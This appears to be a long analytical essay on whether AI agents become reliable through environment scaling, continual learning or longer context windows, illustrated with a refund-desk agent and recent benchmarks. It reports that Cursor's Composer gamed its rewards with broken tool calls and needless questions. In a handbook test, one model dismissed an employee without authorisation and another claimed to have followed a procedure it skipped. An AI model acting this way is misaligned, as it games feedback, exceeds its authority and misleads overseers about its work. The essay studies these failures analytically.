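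Handling refunds is probably more like law and finance than mathematics, because a clerk has to interpret a policy and weigh incomplete evidence. If the pattern holds for larger models, the refund agent would gain little from getting better at mathematics. But the largest model in the study had 32 billion weights, and leading models train on a much wider mixture of tasks.

### Does variety make skills transfer?

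A single skill is a poor test of the claim that thousands of environments would produce general ability, and *RLVE* (2025) is a better one. The researchers trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 environments that none had trained on. Every model did better when trained on a larger collection.

Results for agents that use software tools are similar. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 computer-generated environments made an agent much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to those ten. Training on 100 produced large gains, and 526 produced more. In *Agent-World* (2026), as the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

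The gains don't seem to come only from practising tasks similar to the test. *EnvScaler* (2026) grouped its environments by their similarity to the test and found that similarity wasn't the main source of improvement. It credits general habits of solving problems with tools. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial programming problems in four different environments improved a model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real ones.

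These results are the best evidence so far that many small improvements can become a general one. Barnett and colleagues would expect the change from harm with 10 environments to large gains with 100. But the tests were still fairly similar to the training, since they mostly involved calling software tools or solving self-contained problems. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean several things, including more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules. Agents often fail when the rules change, and the refund agent would face new rules at every shop.

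All of these experiments also measure average success. They show that capability can transfer, but not that consistency does.

### Do test scores rise together?

Outsiders can't run such experiments on the largest models, but they can check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Epoch AI has built an index on the assumption that they do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

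A single number per model fits benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every test listed, from science questions to programming. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. For tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and programming, the median was still 0.68.

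The other half of the variation is mostly indistinguishable from noise, except for a weaker pattern that Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models are good at acting as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate scores by field because a family of models can do better or worse in one field than its general score predicts.

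A high general score doesn't guarantee reliable work either. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest general scores.

### Why correlation does not prove a common cause

Test scores in different areas could rise together even if a fix in one area doesn't carry over to others, because newer models are built with more computation and developers work on many skills at once. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability rise together among children aged five to twelve because both increase with age, although neither causes the other.

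Scores in two areas can rise together even if progress in one doesn't help the other. Suppose a company buys separate training data for refunds and for microscope slides every year, and its successive models score 20%, 50% and 80% on refunds and 25%, 45% and 75% on slides. The two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated, though each could have improved only because of its own data. Epoch AI acknowledges that release dates and computation account for much of the correlation it found, and that comparing models from many different years makes the correlation look stronger.

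*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which test scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" one, models have many independent abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them.

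To tell these worlds apart, we would need to see what happens when a developer improves one skill and leaves another alone. Claude is a rough example. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is some evidence for the contingent world. The author considers this evidence weak and is more persuaded by the heavy spending on specialised environments, though developers might buy those environments even if skills transferred well. Testing models on an unusual task would help, but outsiders don't know what the models have already practised.

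In the contingent world, further scaling would still improve models on every skill developers train for, as long as they can afford the data and computation. The author expects each percentage point of improvement to cost them money. This approach could eventually make models reliable at handling refunds, which thousands of shops need, but it would be a slow and expensive way to make them reliable at working with the slides in one biologist's laboratory.

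## Could learning on the job close the gaps, and how near is it?

On the single-insight view, continual learning is the missing capability. It also matters on the long-tail view, because although the gaps would still be separate, an agent that learned on the job would close them itself, case by case, without waiting for its developers.

How quickly learning on the job closed the gaps would depend on how widely agents shared their lessons. In the earlier example, customer service consists of 100,000 procedures, and the 1,000 most common cover 62% of cases. Suppose the refund agent starts out knowing those 1,000 and learns every other procedure perfectly the first time it meets it, but never applies a lesson to a different procedure. After a year at a shop with 1,000 cases a month, 32% of cases would still be new to it, down from 38%. If 1,000 such shops pooled their lessons, only about 2%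 would be new after one month. An agent at a single shop would therefore gain little from learning case by case, unless it also generalised from each case or learned from other shops.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test discussed below, describes learning with the formula (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e). θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent has saved outside the weights, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that uses e to produce the updated versions, θ′ and s′. Most products today change only s.

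### Written notes and retrieval

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model should finish each task by writing short notes that stay in its context window from then on, and longer documentation that it can search when needed, which is a form of retrieval. The refund agent might write a note to check every parcel in a split shipment with the courier. Chatbots and programming agents already keep notes like this.

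Writing good notes is hard because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know and how that copy would interpret the note. Models also have to recognise when a note is irrelevant. According to the post, the model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up its notes even when they have nothing to do with the task.

Notes also take up space in the model's context window. In the author's example, which uses invented numbers, a model has a window of one million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, that would take 500 days, and by then a newer model might be able to compress the notes. The author suggests, but hasn't tested, training models to write better notes. Each set of notes would be scored by how well fresh copies of the model do with it on similar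 and unrelated tasks, minus a penalty for length.

A note that helps with one kind of work can also do harm in another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds and saved instructions as it went. In one comparison, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when the agent looked up only instructions saved from the same type of task. In another set of 27 comparisons, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than a memory that was never updated, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the one that was never updated.

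### Why new training can erase old skills

The alternative is to change the weights. Researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first. They call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because many skills share the same weights.

Training a model on a new task can damage an old skill, even when the model has room for both. For example, a tiny model might have two weights, a and b, that both start at 1. For ordinary refunds it outputs a + b, and the right answer is 2. For gift-card refunds it outputs a, and the right answer is 3. Training on gift-card refunds alone raises a to 3, which fixes those but changes the answer for ordinary refunds to 4. Training on a mixture of the two would find a = 3 and b = −1, which gets both right. Developers therefore often mix old examples in with the new ones, but a model that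 learned every day would need a suitable supply of old examples every day.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in Transformer, calls it as inevitable in large language models as in the toy models of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a 2026 essay, argues the opposite, noting that developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. The essay also cites studies in which wider networks and pre-trained networks forgot less, partly because different tasks changed different weights.

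The argument from training stages is persuasive, but it shows only that forgetting is manageable when engineers choose the data and test the result. In the previous section's experiments, training on a single skill could damage others. An agent's learning from whatever happened at work would be more like those experiments than like a carefully planned training run.

### Small added weights

One way to protect old skills is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones. The most popular version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in the thin grids, about 0.4% of the layer's total. Removing the thin grids restores the original model exactly.

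This would suit a chain of shops, because each could have its own small add-on to the same model. But LoRA's small size, which makes it cheap, also limits what it can teach. Transformer compares an add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can adjust a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The shop would also have to train a new add-on whenever it switched models, whereas written notes carry over.

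### Retraining on what users do

At least one company regularly updates a deployed model's weights based on how people use it. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding agent Composer on rewards derived from users' reactions, such as whether they kept an edit or sent an annoyed follow-up. The company can produce a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor tests each new version for lost skills before releasing it.

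Cursor reports gains, but they are small. According to daily.dev, users kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waited 10.3% less for a response. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Cursor's method is continual learning in the sense that experience after deployment permanently improves the model. But every user gets the same new version, so the method is better at finding habits that suit most programmers than at learning one team's preferences. Similarly, a refund agent trained on data from 1,000 shops might learn that refunds to closed accounts tend to bounce, but not that one shop accepts late returns of birthday presents. People also still do part of the learning, because engineers chose the rewards and have to correct them when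 the model exploits them.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation moves a lesson from the context window into the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. The student attempts the task, and training adjusts its predictions at each point towards those the teacher would make. Suppose the refund agent gives store credit for gift-card orders 95% of the time when it sees a demonstration, but only 40% without one. Training would push the 40% towards 95%, so the agent would no longer need the demonstration.

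The method is appealing because it needs no separate score and the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying others'. But the teacher is the same model, so the student can learn only what that model can already extract from the demonstration. If the model draws the wrong lesson, training builds that error into its weights. Someone also has to choose which experiences to train on, since a company can't train a model on everything that has been in its context window.

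### Models that change while they run

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights while it is in use. It trains on the material it is processing, for example by predicting what comes next. This is continual learning only if the adjustments last into later work.

Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a larger frozen one. The memory network changes its weights in response to surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds. Fast layers respond to new information immediately, while slow ones preserve what the model has already learned. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks.

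HOPE has between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Transformer, considers it far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, doesn't regard Nested Learning as a breakthrough and says it probably just makes the model forget a little less. HOPE's benchmarks didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real work. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, said the approach might be enough for continual learning but that he doubted it.

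### Getting a useful lesson from experience

A model that never forgot anything would still need a way to determine what to learn. In a training environment, a grader scores each attempt, but at work the agent gets a mixture of complaints, silence and corrections, often long after the decision that caused them. If a customer complains about a refund, the agent may have chosen the wrong amount and need to change what it does, or it may have correctly followed an unpopular policy and should keep doing so.

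A month of one clerk's work is also very little data for training a language model, though a person could learn a lot from it. Liu thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. He says nobody has demonstrated this, and that existing methods, including Nested Learning, rely on people to prepare the data.

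This obstacle is separate from forgetting, so solving one would not solve the other. It overlaps more with the difficulty of noticing mistakes.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Language models acquire many of their skills by predicting text that people wrote. Some sceptics accept that this works for most skills but argue that the ability to keep learning is an exception.

Their main thought experiment starts with a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. A second network watches this and learns to predict the program's next move. Developers then freeze the second network's weights. It may play well, because it has seen good play. But to keep improving as the first program would, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. A computer with unlimited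 power could find the right learning algorithm by searching through every possible one. In practice, the sceptics argue, the only way to know what a large learning algorithm does after a million steps is to run it, and a system that does so is learning by that algorithm rather than by imitation.

This conclusion leaves open whether language models could become superintelligent, and the sceptics accept that a model can imitate a small number of weight changes. A model can also imitate someone who has already spent a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but the sceptics say it can't imitate the process of learning during that month. They expect somebody to invent a method of continual learning that works by changing the weights directly. Cursor's retraining and self-distillation both change the weights directly, so the argument doesn't apply to them, although some sceptics doubt for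 other reasons that self-distillation could produce genuinely new ideas.

In a related argument, the sceptics predict that a language model trained on no linear algebra couldn't build on the material in a linear algebra textbook placed in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model would have to construct all of these concepts within a fixed number of layers each time it produced a token. Its notes wouldn't help, because they would be more unfamiliar text to interpret from scratch. A person reading the same textbook would gradually understand it, and after a few weeks would find the early chapters obvious.

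Critics reply that writing removes the fixed limit. A model can work something out in its last layers, write down the result, and read it with its first layers at the next step. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can easily use. The sceptics answer that the textbook already contains good explanations, so better ones wouldn't help. No one seems to have tested this.

Other critics think the problem lies in the model's design rather than in learning by imitation. If the obstacle is the limited number of steps a transformer (the standard design for language models) can carry out in sequence, it would apply however developers trained the model. A design that carried more of its internal state from one token to the next might overcome it, even if it learned by imitation. One critic also offered a counterexample, an experiment in which a network trained on another program's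 learning history seemed to outperform that program. The critic later agreed that the published graph didn't show this, because the network had probably seen later and better play than the graph included.

The imitation argument matters most for work that requires new concepts, such as founding a field of science. Handling refunds doesn't require any. The rule about split shipments, for example, uses only ideas the agent already has and can be explained in a sentence. So even if the sceptics are right, notes could still close many of the shop's gaps. Jobs with many interacting details that aren't public, such as work on a large company's private software, are likely to be harder.

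### Will scaling produce the same behaviour?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers don't need a new way of learning. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he argues that if developers keep scaling their systems, the systems will end up learning in a way "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks it will lead to a new type of AI and won't hold up progress on the current one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly suggested that a longer context window might be enough.

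Lambert's standard is the right one for the shop, because the owner doesn't care whether the rule about gift cards is stored in the agent's weights or in a file. But the agent has to use what it has stored about as well as an experienced clerk would, and scaling might improve its memory without making it much better at using what it stores.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes a position between Lambert's and the sceptics'. It argues that scaling has already greatly reduced forgetting, and that the larger remaining gap is in positive transfer, where learning earlier tasks makes later ones faster to learn. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one quickly and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have practised far more tasks than any person, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might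 suggest.

According to the essay, combining notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, in which case the main obstacle is the cost and difficulty of updating a model often, or separately for each user. Otherwise, developers might have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in its context window and what it learns in its weights, since the brain has no such boundary. The first possibility seems to fit the long-tail view, since it would take many known parts and a lot of engineering, while the second would require a new insight.

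### Tests of learning over a sequence of tasks

To find out whether an agent learns from experience, a tester has to compare it with the same agent without that experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing column names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

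The researchers ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. Their measure, normalised gain, is the improvement from experience divided by the largest possible improvement. If the refund agent got 60% of cases right when starting afresh and 70% with experience, its gain would be (70 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 25%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six tasks.

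| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything left in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Everything left in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
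| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Everything left in the context window | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Everything left in the context window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Every system learned something, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. With the same model, keeping the whole history in the context window usually worked better than using a system designed to manage memory, which gives Lambert some support. The exceptions were Mem0, which matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad, which gained 9.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.2% for the full history. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them.

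More capable models weren't reliably better learners. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less from experience than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't fit well with the idea that scaling alone makes models better at learning. But the test is small, newer models have since come out, and the difference between the two Claude models could be due to chance. The test also didn't include any method that changes a model's weights.

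*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests longer projects. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer has to decide which fixes an old processor design needs, diagnose a fault, apply the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. Later assignments depend on what the agent did and learned in earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and missing a single requirement, out of about 27 on average, counts as a failure. The agents kept their notes from task to task, but their weights did not change.

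The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 33.17% of the assignments. These scores include a second attempt after a failure, for which the agent received a hint about the broad category of requirement it had missed. Across the 17 systems, the hint and second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

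These scores mix what the agents learned with what they could already do. An agent that learned nothing but had a 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass the same share of the 600 and finish about 26% of the tasks. The later assignments are supposed to be harder, so maintaining that rate might take some learning. Even so, the exam is better evidence that agents are unreliable on long projects than that they are unreliable because they fail to learn.

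### Did 2026 bring a solution?

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

With less than three months of the year left, the public evidence is against Douglas's prediction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments and keep repeating the same errors. The low gains in *Continual Learning Bench* are also evidence against the prediction, though they come from models released earlier in the year.

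But Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and his claim is defensible under a modest definition. Agents that keep useful notes are now common, and Composer improves from use. A company might also have a better method that it hasn't released. None of this amounts to an agent that starts a job as a novice and becomes dependable through experience, which reliability at the refund desk would require. Andrej Karpathy has estimated that the field is three to five major papers away from a solution. If he is right, this one missing capability would take several insights.

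### What would learning change at the refund desk?

An agent that remembered corrections and applied them sensibly would soon stop making mistakes that come from not knowing the shop. After one correction, it would check each parcel in a split shipment. Once the manager told it to, it would accept birthday presents returned a few days late.

An AI that learned on the job would still get some of the rarest cases wrong, because many of them turn up only once, and it might still make random slips. If it failed on 100 of every 1,000 refunds, 60 because of missing know-how and 40 because of random slips, learning all the missing know-how would raise its success rate from 90% to 96%. The remaining slips would be harder to predict than the old gaps, because they would be spread across different kinds of orders.

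Learning could also create new failures. Suppose the agent overpays 30 customers and underpays 30 in a month. If 18 of the underpaid customers complain and only one of the overpaid customers mentions the error, nearly all the feedback will favour larger refunds. An agent that learned to minimise complaints would become more generous, so it would get better feedback while becoming less accurate. Fraudsters could deliberately cause the same problem by complaining about correct refunds. Composer's unnecessary questions show that this kind of mistake already happens in a real product.

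A true lesson can also become outdated. If the shop repaired its order page, the agent might still distrust it, much as agents in the database test kept relying on outdated beliefs. The owner could find and delete a lesson stored in a note, but if it were in the weights, the owner might have to go back to an older version and lose everything the agent had learned since.

The shop would also have to keep testing the agent. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that safety tests done before deployment may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Tests of ordinary reliability may go out of date in the same way. An owner who knows that the agent fails on gift cards can send those orders to a clerk, but this works only while the agent's weaknesses stay the same.

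## Can a longer context window stand in for learning?

An agent could also get to know the refund desk with no change to its weights. The shop would keep everything the agent had read and done there in the agent's context window, including every order, complaint and correction. When a customer asked about a rug that never came, the agent could look through all of last year's split shipments. This approach relies on in-context learning, and Amodei is in effect proposing it when he suggests that a longer window might be enough.

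For a longer context window to replace learning, the agent would have to hold all that text, find the passage that matters, and use it to handle the refund better. Researchers can test these abilities separately, and a model may have one without the others.

### How attention works

A language model uses its context window through attention, a calculation that updates each token with information from the tokens before it. In each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would help at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token contains, and the value is the information itself.

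To process a token, the model compares the token's query with the key of each earlier token. It multiplies the query and key number by number, adds up the products and scales the sum to get a score. An exponential function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model mixes the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel and can pick up on different things.

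Suppose the agent is about to write how it will refund an order paid by gift card, and the policy at the top of the context window is to refund such orders with store credit. If an attention head's query matches the keys in that sentence, the head brings in their values and makes "store credit" a likely continuation. With a different policy in the window, the same weights would produce a different answer.

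Longer text makes it harder for a model to concentrate its attention on the right token. If that token scores 10 points higher than n others, which all score the same, its share of the attention is e^10/(e^10 + n). That is 96% among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To get back to 96% at a million tokens, its lead would have to grow from 10 points to about 17. Models can learn to produce larger gaps in score, so this isn't a fixed limit, but it helps explain why a model can hold a million tokens without using them well.

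### How much memory would a year at work take?

Recomputing every key and value for each new token would be very slow, so the software keeps them in memory. The number of bytes for each token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. That comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A million-token window would therefore take about 330 GB, on top of the memory for the model's weights.

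Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 working hours a year would read 30 million words, or about 40 million tokens. The keys and values for those tokens would take up about 13 terabytes for one agent at one shop. This is a high estimate for text, since few clerks read all day, but it leaves out everything a clerk sees and hears.

The computation grows even faster than the memory. Because each token attends to all the earlier ones, n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons in each head. A year's reading is 40 times as long as a million-token window but requires 1,600 times as many comparisons.

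### What do the shortcuts lose?

Developers can reduce these requirements in several ways. The model in the example already uses one of them, sharing keys and values among its heads. If it had 64 heads, each with its own keys and values, it would need eight times as much memory. The table shows some other methods applied to the 40 million tokens, with illustrative settings.

| Method | Memory | Main risk |
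| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every key and value | 13.1 TB | Attention spreads over too much text |
| Sparse attention: keep everything, but read only the 2,000 most promising tokens at each step | 13.1 TB, with 0.7 GB read at each step | The selection misses the right passage |
| Sliding window: keep only the latest 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | Everything older is gone |
| Compression: use half a byte for each number instead of 2 bytes | 3.3 TB | Similar passages become harder to tell apart |
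| Summaries one hundredth as long as the original | 131 GB | The summary leaves out something that matters later |

Sparse attention of this kind saves computation but not storage, because the model might need any earlier token later. It also depends on a quick guess about which tokens are relevant. When the agent refunds a missing rug, it might select passages about rugs and miss the one about split shipments, which mentions only parcels.

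Summaries save the most while still covering the whole year, but the losses add up when an agent keeps summarising its own summaries. According to Patel's account for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Claude Code condensed its session every 30 minutes, which would mean 16 summaries in an eight-hour day. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail has a 44% chance of surviving all 16.

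OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. It has therefore added an experimental feature to Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows, including for details it never noted. Searching works only if the agent realises there is something to search for.

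### Can models find what the window holds?

Advertised context windows have grown little since 2024. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google offered a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Anthropic followed two years later with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1, dropped to 256,000 with GPT-5.2, and returned to a million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A person would need about 50 hours, or six working days, to read a million tokens.

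Models have become better at finding things in a window of that length. A common test, MRCR v2, gives the model a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for poems on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, for example the third. The table lists models roughly in order of release, with their scores on the version that has eight such requests and about half a million to a million tokens.

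| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.1% |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from OpenAI, and the one for Meta's Muse Spark comes from AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026). The other four appear in a blog post by CodingFleet, a software vendor. Developers usually run this test on their own models. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* lists eight results, all self-reported and unverified.

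The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts. If the scores hold up, he seems right about finding a passage when the model is told exactly what to look for. But a customer at the refund desk won't mention the rule about split shipments, so the agent has to work out that the rule applies.

### Can models apply what they have just read?

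*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on tasks that depended on new material they were given. Experts spent about 20 hours preparing each of the 500 sets of material. They invented content, such as a fictional country's legal system, altered real documents, or chose very obscure ones. Models solved less than 1% of the tasks without the material. With it, they solved 17.2% on average, and the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

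Models did worse on longer inputs, but length can't be the main reason for the low scores, because inputs averaged only 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window. Strict marking explains part of the result, since a solution had to meet every criterion and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

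The failures also show that finding relevant material and applying it are different abilities. GPT-5.1 overlooked relevant material in 55% of its failures and misused it in 62%, with some failures counted in both. For Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, the figures were 66% and 63%. Stronger models overlooked less material but misused it about as often. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery using a fictional manual. It correctly refused to call a function that wasn't in the manual but left out the required request for airspace.

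Models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data or work inside a simulation, solving 11.8% of such tasks on average. This weakness matters for the proposal because much of what a clerk learns in a year is not written down as a rule. The agent would have to infer from the refusals, complaints and courier reports in its records that the order page is wrong about split shipments.

These models date from 2025, and it is hard to tell how much better current ones are. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench* (2026) puts Hy3 first with 23.8%, but it ranks only three models, none of them a current flagship. Hy3 also comes from Tencent, whose researchers helped create the test. *CL-bench Life* (2026) used messier material, such as group chats and fragments of people's records, which is closer to what a year at work would produce. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks.

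### Following a company handbook

A test from July 2026 more closely resembles the refund desk. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) put agents in simulated companies with email, chat, calendars and files, and gave them routine work governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The researchers changed the rules for each of the 65 tasks, so an agent couldn't rely on a remembered policy. Programs then checked whether the agent had done what the handbook required and nothing it forbade.

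The best of 30 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%, even though the longest handbook had only 79,000 tokens and the model scored 91.5% on MRCR v2 at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Here too, an attempt failed if it missed any of about 13 criteria. When the researchers allowed one miss, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an important safeguard, such as waiting for a required approval.

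In several failures, the agent found the rule and still broke it. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a different person, a vice-president, ordered one by email. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation from the two people, found none, and dismissed the employee anyway. In another task, Opus 4.8 checked who had approved a $7,500 expense and found that a junior analyst had approved his own, but then reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion that he was the finance controller.

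Other agents skipped the check. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a lab result that was one day too old. It had not opened the file, yet it reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Panavas and colleagues think models treat a handbook as one more source, which influences them less as other text arrives. They recommend enforcing the most important rules with ordinary software that blocks forbidden actions. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so gains from showing that models need more of it, but they have published the tasks and grading programs for others to check.

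### Does experience in the window build up?

A clerk's experience should also help when conditions change. Asawa and colleagues, whose tests of learning over a sequence of tasks appear in the previous section, measured this by comparing an agent's gain on the first case after a change, such as renamed database tables, with its gain on later cases under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first case, and its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried the most over from one set of conditions to the next, but adapted less well to new information.

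*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed team, followed five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks. Average performance closely fitted the curve S(t) = Smax/(1 + (tmid/t)^β), where t is the time spent on the task, Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time the model takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply performance rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 0.55, tmid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. These values give a score of 0.51 after 12 hours and 0.55 after 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, so the extra time would add only 0.04. The same extra time would add about 0.11 to GPT-5.5's score.

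The curve may not hold so far beyond the 12 hours it describes. The scores also reflect both learning and having more time to finish the work. But if the curve is roughly right, giving these models a longer record of their own work would not make them dependable.

### Did scaling or new methods bring the gains?

Holding more text has required new methods, such as sparse attention and compression, as well as more hardware.

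The evidence on finding a passage in a long context is mixed. OpenAI's score on MRCR v2 rose from 36.6% to 96.3% between March and September 2026, with little change in the advertised window. OpenAI credits Astra's general improvement to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but doesn't single out a cause for this gain. Anthropic's score fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which CodingFleet calls a deliberate trade-off for honesty. Whatever the reason, a newer model isn't automatically better at finding passages, so the choice of training probably matters as well as scale.

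Models have improved more slowly at applying the text. Newer models do help, as Fable 5 raised the best handbook score from 21.9% to 36.2%. Letting a model reason for longer added at most three percentage points and made one model worse. In Dou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.1. How the surrounding software manages the text can matter as much as the model. In Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* (2026), GPT-5 mini solved 12% to 26% of tasks, depending on the method. OpenAI says Astra is better than previous models at keeping to earlier constraints as a task changes, but gives no score on either test.

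### Lasting skill or access to notes?

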